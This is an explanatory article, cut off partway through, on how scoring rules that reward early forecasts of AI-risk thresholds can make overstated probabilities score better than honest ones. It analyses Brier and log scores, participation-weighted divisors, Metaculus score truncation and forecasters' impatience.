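# How rewards for timeliness distort calibration in early warning of AI risks

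## Calibration, scoring and the value of an early warning

An early warning of an AI risk is a forecast or an alarm that comes before the harm, for example before a model can help a novice make a weapon or before a fault in a widely used system spreads. Such warnings come from forecasting websites, prediction markets, expert surveys, companies' tests of their own models, and software that monitors AI systems while they work. Because warnings are more valuable when they come early, many schemes for paying or ranking forecasters and monitors reward an early correct call more than a late one. This can make it advantageous to express more confidence than the evidence supports.

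Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster is asked how likely Google is to report, before the end of 2028, that one of its models has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rulebook for severe risks, sets that threshold at a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, for about the same cost. The forecaster reads the published test results and answers 20%.

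The forecaster is invented, but real people regularly answer questions like this. In October 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing a machine-learning research threshold before the end of 2027. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an earlier survey of 421 people, open from late November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 a model that scored "High" or above for the help it could give with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median answer was 30%, according to the research group Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, its first product with a "high" rating for biological risk. The question resolved Yes.

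### Calibration and sharpness

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents underestimated the risk. Their written reasons support that conclusion, because many of them did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. The 30% forecast alone doesn't support it, because an event with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, and this may have been one of those times.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, take this definition from the statistician Philip Dawid. Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record, so it can't be judged from a single forecast.

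Calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose 20 out of 100 questions about danger thresholds end in a crossing. One forecaster answers 20% to all of them and has perfect calibration, but can't tell anyone which models to worry about. Another answers 80% to twenty of the questions, of which 16 end in a crossing, and 5% to the other eighty, of which 4 do. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more informative. Statisticians call the difference sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. As *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, and the usual advice is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) credits the meteorologists Murphy and Wilks with the rule that calibration comes before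 sharpness.

Honest forecasts made long in advance tend to be less sharp, because less evidence is in. In *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, those issued at noon UTC became less sharp the further ahead they looked. When someone makes a bold forecast two years ahead of an AI threshold, readers should therefore ask what the forecaster knows that others don't. Sometimes there is a good answer. If there isn't, the forecast is a case of premature overconfidence, meaning a probability or an alarm more extreme than the evidence at the time supports.

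### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Platforms that pay or rank forecasters need to score each forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the opening case, a forecast of 20% scores $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$ if the threshold is crossed and $0.2^2 = 0.04$ if it never is.

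Suppose the forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance of happening but considers reporting a different probability. Their expected score is the average of the scores they would get if the event does and doesn't happen, weighted 20% and 80% to match their belief.

| Reported probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
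| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest report has the best expected score, and this holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes $p$ and reports $r$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The second term is a penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when $r = p$. The score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability they believe.

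The log score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so higher is better and the maximum is zero. For a belief of 20%, reports of 10%, 20% and 40% have expected log scores of about −0.54, −0.50 and −0.59, so the honest report again has the best expected score. The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes, because a Brier score can't get worse than 1 but a log score can fall without limit. Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose scores build on the log score, gives an example in its *Scores FAQ*. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

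A scoring rule can look plausible and still be improper. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that sets the score equal to the probability assigned to the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only on average, so a few scores are weak evidence of calibration. Epoch AI's write-up covers three questions on OpenAI's risk ratings that resolved clearly, all Yes, with median forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30%. Their Brier scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But the three ratings came from one company in one year and probably rose for related reasons, so these scores are not enough to call the respondents miscalibrated.

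Proper scores also reward forecasters for gathering information. If two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, the one with extra information gets the better expected score. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes this for scores under which only the honest forecast is optimal. Forecasters therefore have a reason to read one more set of test results even without a bonus for speed.

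### Events with a date and events without one

Unlike an election, which is scheduled, a model crossing a danger threshold is an unscheduled event that can happen at any time before a forecast's deadline. A forecast that the model will cross the threshold can therefore be confirmed as early as the first month, but it can't be proven wrong until the deadline.

Hoga and Lehmann, who use the terms "time-fixed" and "time-varying", hand-sorted the 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus in August 2024. Of these, 775 were about scheduled events, and 798 were about unscheduled events and could resolve early only as "yes". Another 197 could resolve early only as "no", as our question would if it were reworded to "Will Google get to the end of 2028 without reporting a crossing?" The remaining 235 were ambiguous or could resolve early either way.

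Most AI warnings concern unscheduled events, because nobody sets the date on which a capability appears or an accident happens. A developer finds out what a model can do by training and testing it. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report* (2025), a question about the company's risk levels for AI self-improvement, stays open until 2041. Late in 2025, its 45 forecasters collectively predicted December 2028 for the "High" level. In Hoga and Lehmann's data, about two thirds of the AI predictions in the two large groups were on unscheduled events. Some AI questions concern scheduled events, such as whether a company will announce a product at a particular conference, but these are rarely the ones that worry people most.

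The honest probability of an unscheduled event changes even when there is no news. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance of a crossing in January 2027 and thinks the monthly chance stays the same throughout the 24 months. If Google has reported nothing by January 2028, the forecast should have fallen to about 11%, because half the time has gone. A forecaster who cuts the number every month may only be accounting for the shorter time left.

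### Alarms, lead time and the two ways to fail

A probability can take any value from 0 to 100%, while an alarm is either raised or not. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event within the stated period, and a missed event is one that happens without a prior warning.

A warning can prove false only if it covers a stated period. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels to flag when a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that model reached the alert threshold for cyberattack capabilities but not the danger level itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records the same pattern for an earlier model. Neither alert was false when it was triggered, but each would become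 false if the danger level still had not been reached by the next assessment.

OpenAI's biological risk warnings show how lead time can be used to prepare. On 25 February 2025, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for its deep research tool, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It said it was putting more into safeguards and building harder tests, and it urged others to prepare, for instance by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. On 17 July, 142 days later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat the new model as "High" and switch on the matching safeguards.

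Lead time is valuable because protection takes time to build. For a model that can automate AI research, Google recommends security that includes isolating the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and hardening data centres, which presumably takes months. If the work takes six months, a warning one month ahead leaves time for only a fraction of it, while a warning three years ahead may be little more useful than one a year ahead. Under its framework, Google can also test more often, or move its alert thresholds, when progress becomes so fast that the safety buffer looks too small.

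In its July announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. The event the survey respondents had been forecasting was therefore itself an alarm. The 142 days run from a warning to a company's decision, and nobody knows how long before or after that decision a model first had the capability.

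### The forms a timeliness reward can take

A timeliness reward is any rule or circumstance that makes an early correct call worth more than a late one. Some are deliberate, and others are side effects of how a platform or a profession works.

- Weights on dates. The organiser makes a forecast count for more on some days than on others. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast during the opening stretch of many tournament questions, to stop people copying it, and has sometimes let that stretch make up half or even all of a forecaster's coverage, meaning the share of the question's life with a forecast standing.
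- Penalties for days without a forecast. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to AI agents, averages an agent's daily scores over all the days a question is open and enters 0 for each day before the first forecast. Metaculus also enters 0 for the time before a first forecast. In its five-day example, a forecaster who starts on day two scores 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. The zero hurts only people who expected to do better than zero.
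- Payment when the event happens. The points, money or attention arrive as soon as the outcome is known. For an unscheduled event, that can be next week if the answer is Yes and years away if it is No.
- Trading profit. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if the event happens. A trader who buys at 20 cents and sells at 60 cents after some alarming news makes 40 cents without waiting for the event.
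- Credit for being first. Prizes and reputation go to the person who made the call before everyone else.
- Bonuses for fast detection. A test of automated monitors gives more points the sooner a monitor flags an attack or a fault.

Metaculus combines several of these. It averages scores over time and, as Hoga and Lehmann point out, awards points soon after moderators settle the outcome.

### What such a reward can change

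A timeliness reward can change when people look for evidence. If the forecaster in the opening case loses points for every day without a forecast, they may read the test results in January instead of putting it off until summer. The forecast is still 20%, and they still believe it. Reading the results early may even lead them to make a bolder forecast than they would otherwise have made that month, which is not premature if the evidence supports it.

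The reward can also change the probability people state. If a forecaster believes 20% but writes 35%, the exaggeration adds $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ to the expected penalty under the Brier score. Writing 25% adds only 0.0025. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance between belief and report, a proper score only weakly discourages small exaggerations, and even a modest reward for being early and right can outweigh the penalty. How far the best report moves from the forecaster's belief depends on the event weight, $w$, which is how many times more a forecast counts if the event happens than if it does not.

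Finally, the reward can change how much evidence people need before they raise an alarm. A company that used to wait for proof may start to act on suspicion, even though its beliefs about the risk haven't changed. This need not be a mistake, since someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance, and says so, can have good reasons to raise an alarm. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed event would each do. Raising an alarm becomes premature overconfidence when the evidence is too weak for the claim being made.

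A distorted probability or a hasty alarm can be premature overconfidence, but starting the search for evidence sooner cannot. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. A forecaster who reports 35% in January may have done the reading early and believe that figure, or may believe 20% and report a higher number to earn points for an early warning. A single outcome can't distinguish the two forecasters, but a long record can, because events given a 35% chance will happen about 35% of the time for the first and about 20% of the time for the second.

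## Time-weighted scores and when they stop rewarding honesty

A question open from January 2027 through December 2028 collects forecasts on more than 700 days. Most platforms score the forecast standing on each day and average the results into one score. An organiser who wants early warnings can give January 2027 more weight than December 2028. The score still rewards honest forecasts as long as forecasters know a day's weight when they enter that day's forecast. It stops rewarding honesty if the event happening makes the weight larger, which a careless choice of divisor can cause.

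### Weights fixed in advance

Suppose the organiser publishes a weight $a_t$ for each day $t$ before the question opens. On day $t$ the forecaster believes $p_t$ and reports $r_t$. Write $S(r,1)$ for the score of a report $r$ if the event happens and $S(r,0)$ for its score if it doesn't. The report then adds this much to the expected total:

$$a_t\,[\,p_t\,S(r_t,1) + (1-p_t)\,S(r_t,0)\,].$$

No other day's term contains $r_t$. The bracket is the expected value of an ordinary proper score, so it is best at $r_t = p_t$, and multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change that. So the weights can rise, fall or jump from day to day. An organiser could double them in the week after a new model comes out, provided the doubling is fixed before people forecast and applies whatever the answer turns out to be.

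The weights do change how much a forecaster gains by working early. Suppose the forecaster in the opening case believes 20% before reading Google's test results. They think there is a one-in-four chance that the results will move them to 50%, and that otherwise the results will move them to 10%. Their expected Brier score is 0.16 if they don't read the results. If they do, it is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and 0.09 at a forecast of 10%, which averages 0.13 given those odds. Reading the results therefore improves the expected score by 0.03 for as long as they inform the forecast, and someone who reads them in early January instead of early April gets that improvement for the first three months too.

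| Monthly weights over 24 months | Share of total weight in the first three months | Gain from reading three months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Falling: 24, 23, …, 1 | 23% | 0.0069 |
| Equal | 12.5% | 0.0038 |
| Rising: 1, 2, …, 24 | 2% | 0.0006 |

The early reading is more than eleven times as valuable under falling weights as under rising weights. In every row, the best forecast is 20% before the reading and 50% or 10% after it.

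### Days without a forecast

Giving early forecasts more weight achieves little if the platform ignores days when a forecaster had no forecast standing. Much of the research on forecasting tournaments averages each person's Brier score over only the days when they had one. Forecasters can then improve their scores by waiting until the question gets easier, as Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight*. Their paper compares three scores that assign a value to the missing days.

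The mean daily Brier score fills a missing day with that day's average score among everyone who had a forecast. The ignorance-prior Brier score fills it with the score for giving every answer the same probability, which is 0.25 for a yes-or-no question. (Schuler and colleagues add up the errors on both answers, so all their Brier scores are twice as large as the ones here.) The time-weighted Brier score fills missing days in the same way as the ignorance-prior score, but also gives later days more weight.

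None of these fill-in values depends on what the forecaster later reports, so honest reporting still gives the best expected score. They do affect when to start. An honest forecaster who believes $p$ expects a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is never above 0.25. Under the ignorance-prior score, starting at once therefore can't hurt on average, and it helps anyone whose belief differs from 50%. Under the mean daily score, starting helps only people who expect to score better than the crowd that day. Everyone else does better to wait and receive the crowd's score, which usually improves as they wait.

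Metaculus gives forecasters zero for the days before their first forecast, which can either encourage them to start early or give them a reason to wait. On the platform's Baseline score, a 50% forecast earns zero, so a forecaster who believes 20% expects to gain about 28 points a day by starting. On its Peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, zero is average performance, so somebody who expects to do worse than average has no reason to start early. Under an older tournament rule, Metaculus also gave zero for every day to a bot that copied the median forecast.

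How harshly to penalize missing forecasts is a matter of judgement. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, proposed giving a missing day the worst possible Brier score, as if the absent forecaster had been certain and wrong. An honest forecast would still have been best, but entering 50% without any thought would have cut the day's penalty by three quarters. A platform that used this rule would probably collect a lot of placeholder forecasts. The 2025 version lowered the penalty to 0.25.

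### Why the time-weighted score punishes late errors

A time-weighted score counts late errors more heavily, though its name might suggest a bonus for being early. In the version that Schuler and colleagues recommend as the default, the weight is the number of the day, so an error on day 100 counts a hundred times as much as the same error on day 1.

Three people forecast the probability of Yes each day on a four-day question that resolves Yes. Ana forecasts 30%, 30%, 80%, 80%. Ben forecasts 80%, 80%, 30%, 30%. Chen makes no forecast for the first two days, then forecasts 80% on each of the last two.

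| Score (lower is better) | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.040 |
| Ignorance-prior | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.145 |
| Time-weighted (weights 1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.175 | 0.355 | 0.103 |

Ana and Ben made the same errors in the opposite order, and only the time-weighted score gives them different scores. The argument for preferring Ana is that forecasting gets easier as information arrives, so someone who is right when little is known and wrong later was probably lucky at the start. Schuler and colleagues consider the objection that early accuracy is more useful to decision-makers, who often have to act early. They reply that only skill produces good early forecasts consistently, and that lucky early forecasts will eventually be followed by unlucky ones.

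That is a good reason to weight late errors more heavily when the aim is to find out who is skilled, but a weaker one when the aim is to get people to read test results in January. The time-weighted score encourages an early start by penalizing missed days. Rising weights reduce that penalty for the early days, so in Chen's result a forecaster who arrives late scores better than under the ignorance-prior rule. Steeper weights remove the penalty almost completely. In the exponential version that Schuler and colleagues also test, the last day alone carries 63% of the weight on any question longer than a few days.

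They tested the scores on data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, which stayed open for 112 days on average, and yield 414,168 scores. The ordinary Brier score was only moderately related to the others, with regression coefficients between 0.63 and 0.69. The scores that penalize missing days agreed closely with one another, with coefficients between 0.94 and 1.00. The coefficient between the ignorance-prior score and the recommended time-weighted score was 0.99, statistically indistinguishable from 1. Nearly all the difference from the ordinary Brier score therefore came from penalizing missing days, and the rising weights added very little.

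Short training courses and ordinary teamwork were associated with better ordinary Brier scores but had no detectable relation to the scores that penalize missing forecasts. Schuler and colleagues suggest that courses and team meetings delay forecasts by taking up time. Teams of "superforecasters", the top 2% in earlier rounds, did well on every score and best on the time-weighted one. Their coefficient there was −0.85 (negative is better), 0.07 stronger than on the ignorance-prior score and 0.29 stronger than on the ordinary Brier score.

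For this reason, Schuler and colleagues recommend making the time-weighted score the default. In their simulation, it also tracked forecasters' true skill more consistently than the alternatives did, but the simulation assumed that skilled people tend to start early. The advantage disappeared when they set the assumed links between skill, delay and the other personal traits to zero. The tournament data can't show whether a time-weighted score makes people exaggerate, because the researchers applied it years after the forecasts came in.

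### When the event itself changes the weight

Suppose now that a forecast has an event weight of $w$, so it counts $w$ times if the event happens and once if it doesn't. The expected score of a report $r$ becomes

$$w\,p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

Divide this by $wp + 1 - p$, which doesn't depend on the report, and the result is

$$q\,S(r,1) + (1-q)\,S(r,0), \qquad q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

That is the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes $q$. If the score is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report is optimal, someone who believes $p$ does best by reporting $q$. The answer is the same for the Brier score and the log score.

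The formula is easier to remember in odds, because the event weight multiplies them. A belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so with an event weight of 4 the best report is 4 to 4, or 50%.

| Event weight | Belief 1% | Belief 10% | Belief 20% | Belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 5% | 36% | 56% | 83% |
| 26 | 21% | 74% | 87% | 96% |

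An event weight above 1 pushes every reported probability up, and the smallest probabilities grow by the largest factor. This is a problem for AI risk, where many of the warnings that matter concern events with a probability of a few per cent. A reader who knew the event weight could undo the exaggeration by dividing the reported odds by it, but only if the forecaster had exaggerated by the full amount that the rule rewards.

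If the weight varies with the date of the event, $w$ is the forecast's average weight in cases where the event happens, divided by its average weight in cases where it doesn't. A forecaster who prefers to get points sooner has an event weight above 1 even under a fair score, but the cases below don't depend on this impatience.

### How a 10% belief becomes a 74% forecast

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found an event weight hidden in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and other sites that run on Cultivate Labs software. These sites multiply a forecaster's average Brier score by their participation rate, the share of the question's days on which they had a forecast standing. The 2020 note by Schuler and colleagues gives the full formula, in which the site subtracts the median forecaster's score before multiplying.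 This hardly affects the incentive, because a forecaster has almost no control over the median.

The problem arises because the sites count only the days a question is open. If an event ends a 100-day question on day 10, a person who forecast on all ten days has a participation rate of 100%. If the event never happens, those ten days are only 10% of the question. A forecast from the first ten days therefore counts ten times as much when the event happens on day 10 as when it never happens.

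In Sempere and Lawsen's proof, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after the question opens. Otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves No. The forecaster reports $r$ for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. The later forecast is perfect, so only the first one costs anything:

$$0.1\,(1-r)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,r^2.$$

The expression is smallest at $r = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346) = 0.743$. With an event weight of $52/2 = 26$, the weighting formula gives the same answer, $2.6/(2.6+0.9)$, or 74%. A forecaster who honestly reports 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081, compared with 0.026 for reporting 74%.

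Sempere and Lawsen go on to a more extreme case, a forecaster who believes 1% on a question where the chance lasts for one day in two years. They give the best report as 99.86% and conclude that forecasters who believe 1% have an incentive to enter 100%. There is a slip in the arithmetic. Their calculation is $1/(1 + 1/730)$, which puts a 1 where the belief of 0.01 should stand. The event weight is 730, so the correct figure is

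$$\frac{730 \times 0.01}{730 \times 0.01 + 0.99} = \frac{7.3}{8.29} \approx 88\%.$$

Someone who believed 50% would do best to report 99.86%. Their general claim still holds, because a large enough event weight can push the best report for any belief arbitrarily close to 100%. But for a belief of 1%, that report rounds to 100% only once the event weight reaches about 19,700, equivalent to one day in 54 years. Sempere and Lawsen note that these sites rarely have questions longer than two years and count only one forecast a day, so the best report for a 1% belief would rarely exceed about 88%.

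These examples are severe because all the danger comes at the start. Sempere and Lawsen use the Cuban missile crisis as an illustration. If a site had asked, when the crisis began, about the chance of a nuclear exchange within two years, the risk would have been concentrated in the first weeks and the incentive to exaggerate would have been close to its strongest.

### Late weights make the exaggeration worse

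A two-period example shows how the choice of weights matters. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first period. If it doesn't, the question resolves No at the end of the second, and the forecaster, knowing this, reports 0% in that period. The organiser multiplies each period's score by a chosen weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the weights for the periods the question lasted. The first forecast therefore determines the whole score if the event happens, but only part of it otherwise.

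| Weights of the two periods | First forecast's share if the event happens | Its share if it doesn't | Event weight | Best first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 33% |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 43% |
| Any, with the divisor fixed in advance | the same in both cases | the same in both cases | 1 | 20% |

Of the first three rows, the one that rewards early forecasts most has the smallest distortion. Weights that rise over time cause the most distortion, because an early event removes the heavily weighted later periods and the lightly weighted early forecast then determines the whole score. With weights of 1 and 2, the exaggerated report improves the expected Brier score by about 18%, compared with 3% for weights of 2 and 1.

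Those weights of 1 and 2 come from the recommended time-weighted Brier score on a two-day question. Schuler and colleagues state that the score is strictly proper, which is true if the length of the question is known from the start. Their formula divides by the sum of the weights over the days on which a question "was forecastable", which can mean the days on the schedule or the days until the answer came out. If it means the days until the answer came out, the score isn't proper for unscheduled events, as the 43% shows.

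The ambiguity matters in practice because the paper's own examples include questions that can end early. One asks whether Bashar al-Assad will remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012, where an early end can only mean No. The formula then works in reverse, putting the larger weight on No and rewarding early forecasts that are too pessimistic about his survival. Another asks whether Elon Musk will acquire Twitter, and there the news arrives before the scheduled end. An organiser who adopts the time-weighted score should use the question's scheduled length.

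The distortion can arise even when the risk is constant over time. In the opening case, the forecaster gives a crossing a 20% chance over 24 months, with the same chance each month. Suppose a platform scores the forecasts monthly and averages the scores over the months the question lasted. With equal weights, the first month's forecast has an event weight of almost exactly 4, and the best report in January 2027 is 50%. The best report is 37% with falling weights (24, 23, …, 1) and about 87% with rising weights (1, 2, …, 24).

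A year later, if nothing has happened, most of the reward for exaggerating has gone. With equal weights, the best-scoring report in January 2028 is about 14%, and the honest one is 11%. Anyone following the forecast would have seen it fall from 50% to 14% in a year without news and might reasonably have concluded that the danger had passed, although the true probability fell only from 20% to 11%.

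### Whether forecasters respond

There is little evidence that people exaggerate in this way. Sempere and Lawsen cite a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They judged the crowd's initial forecast far too high, as the scoring rule would encourage. He had held the office for 2,346 days, so Laplace's rule, a standard way to turn a past record into a probability, gives about a 7% chance of his leaving within the next 182 days. But this is only one question, and forecasters may have known things about Thai politics that made his record a poor guide.

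Sempere and Lawsen don't think the forecasters were gaming the score. They suggest that a faulty rule can have an effect without anyone noticing, because people treat scores as feedback and copy whatever seemed to work, and because those whose habits happen to suit the rule rise on the leaderboard. Good Judgment Open has used its leaderboard to recruit superforecasters, so a faulty rule could affect who gets recruited.

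They also ask whether the rule made "extremizing" look better than it was. Extremizing means pushing a crowd's combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, and the Good Judgment Project used it to win the IARPA tournament. In one of their examples, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days. The honest forecasts fall from 68% to 0%, while the extremized ones start at 75% and fall faster. Extremizing lowers the expected penalty from 0.193 to 0.182 under the participation-weighted score, but raises it from 0.154 to 0.160 under a proper version.

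These differences are small, and Sempere and Lawsen guess that the flaw has also had little overall effect on what is known about extremizing. The superforecasters' reported lead over rival teams was 35% to 72%, too large for this flaw to explain. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but that the other participants voted against correcting it. Its professional superforecasters work on a platform that uses a proper scoring rule.

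### Score truncation at Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem by dividing by the scheduled length. If a question ends early, it enters a score of 0 for all the time between the resolution and the scheduled close, and those zeros count in the average. Metaculus calls this score truncation. (Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice, in which the site shortens the period it divides by, so their advice not to truncate means the same thing as Metaculus' policy of truncating.)

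In effect, each day becomes a separate small question with a fixed weight. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without truncation, a forecaster could start near 100%, because only a Yes can resolve the question early, and lower the forecast later. With truncation, the first forecast in the two-period case makes up the same share of the score whether or not the event happens, so the best report is again 20%.

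Entering zeros works because they are the same for every forecaster. Suppose the platform instead let the last forecast before the event keep earning points until the scheduled close. A forecast from the first month could then earn points for 24 months if the event happened right away, but for only one month if it didn't and the forecaster updated, so the event weight would return.

The drawback of truncation is that the earliest warnings earn the fewest points. On the Baseline score, an 80% forecast earns +68 if the event happens. A forecaster who gives 80% from the first day of a 24-month question gets all 68 points if the event comes at the end, but only $68 \times 3/24 = 8.5$ if it comes after three months, when the warning was arguably most needed. Sempere and Lawsen report that new users expressed surprise about this so often that Metaculus added an explanation to its help pages.

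The low score doesn't give forecasters a reason to misreport, because they can't delay the event. It can still affect which questions they choose to work on, since a question likely to end soon has fewer scored days. An organiser can offset this by deciding in advance to give the early days more weight. If the first three months carried half the total weight, the same correct warning would earn 34 points, and forecasters would still do best by reporting honestly each day.

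Truncation also assumes that people keep their forecasts up to date. Suppose the forecaster in the opening case plans to enter one number and never return. That number will stand for 24 months if there is no crossing, but only about 12 on average if there is one. The event weight is then about one half, and the best single number is 11%, even though the forecaster believes 20% on the day they enter it. The 11% is the average of the honest forecasts over the time the number will stand. A first-day crowd forecast that includes many such people may therefore be somewhat too low, which is more dangerous for a warning system than being too high.

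Metaculus has been adjusting these trade-offs for a decade. Its *New scoring system* (2016) announced a score that rewarded predicting early and being right for as long as possible, and that removed a concern about early resolutions. But a last-minute forecast now counted for very little, so Metaculus was considering basing part of the score on the final prediction.

Basing part of the score on the final forecast would have been a serious mistake for unscheduled events. If "final" means the forecast standing when the question resolves, then a forecast made before the last day becomes final only if the event happens that day. Otherwise the forecaster can replace it the next day. That part of the score would therefore reward saying 100% every day before the last. Metaculus now offers a similar "spot" score that avoids this problem by counting only the forecast standing at a time set in advance,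 usually when the platform reveals the crowd's forecast.

### Coverage and hidden periods

Metaculus has also rewarded early forecasting through coverage, the fraction of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster has a forecast standing. Until March 2024, a forecaster's share of a tournament's prize money was proportional to their coverage times the exponential of their total score. Two people who first forecast on the same day got the same coverage, whether they entered 5% or 95%. Unlike coverage, the exponential rewarded taking risks.

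Hiding the crowd's forecast at the start makes coverage a stronger incentive. Someone who waits to copy the crowd can get at most 50% coverage if the hidden period counts for half, and none if it counts for all. In the latter case, someone who waits on every question wins nothing, however accurate their forecasts are. The organiser sets these percentages beforehand, so they don't create an event weight. They may well encourage people who have read little to forecast hastily, and those forecasts will be less sharp if they are honest.

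Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each forecaster's Peer scores over a tournament and paid prizes in proportion to the square of the total. The formula no longer includes coverage as a separate factor, although starting late can still lower a forecaster's score.

### What the Cultivate sites do now

It is less clear whether Good Judgment Open still has the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen described the rule in 2021, relying on Good Judgment's 2019 explanation. In an undated comment, a Cultivate Labs developer who posts as BenRoesch says that forecasters accumulate points each day relative to the crowd, and that not forecasting is effectively worth the median score. The developer defends the system as a way to reward people who are early and accurate, but doesn't mention questions that close early.

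The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the best-documented sister site, used Cultivate's software and gathered 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people before it closed. Its predecessors were called Foretell and INFER. According to RAND, the final leaderboards rank forecasters by relative Brier score. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) names the same score and explains that people who quit a question receive no scores for later days, but it doesn't cover how an early ending changes the weight of the days before it. The relative Brier score therefore remained in use after Sempere and Lawsen's criticism, but these accounts don't show whether the scoring was corrected or still used the old divisor.

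Some of the site's questions were about AI, including whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the general public in 2023. OpenAI didn't, so the question ran to the end of the year. Under the 2021 rule, if OpenAI had released GPT-5 a tenth of the way through the question's life, the forecasts made before the release would have counted ten times as much as they did. RAND scored some other questions, such as whether Iran would attack US forces within six months, in monthly slices. If each slice has its own average, an event can shorten only the slice it falls in. The largest possible event weight for a single day's forecast then drops from about 180 to about 31, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

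## Rewards paid when the event happens

Metaculus keeps the event weight out of its scores by dividing by a question's scheduled length, but the date when forecasters receive their points can bring that weight back. The forecaster in the opening case gets their points in spring 2027 if Google reports a crossing that March, but not until the end of 2028 if Google never reports one. A forecaster who prefers to get points sooner therefore has a reason to report a probability higher than the 20% they believe.

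Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who openly described this incentive. The forecasting site Foretell asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. @yagudin, a user ranked in the site's top 1%, commented that a Yes would bring a lot of points, but a No was years away and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". For someone who puts no value on the score after a No, the best report is 100%, whatever they believe. Foretell also used the faulty divisor described above, which pushed forecasts in the same direction.

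### How impatience creates an event weight

Economists measure impatience with a discount rate. *Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) reports an average annual rate of 33% across laboratory and field experiments after correcting for publication bias, though individual results varied widely. At that rate, a person values a reward today as much as one a third larger a year from now.

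Hoga and Lehmann use a best-of-three series between Alice and Bob to show how discounting affects a forecast. Alice has won the first match, so she can win the series in the second match or the third, while Bob can win it only in the third. A forecaster states the probability that Alice will win the series and receives a payment based on a proper score as soon as the series ends. The forecaster values a payment after the second match $1+r$ times as much as the same payment after the third.

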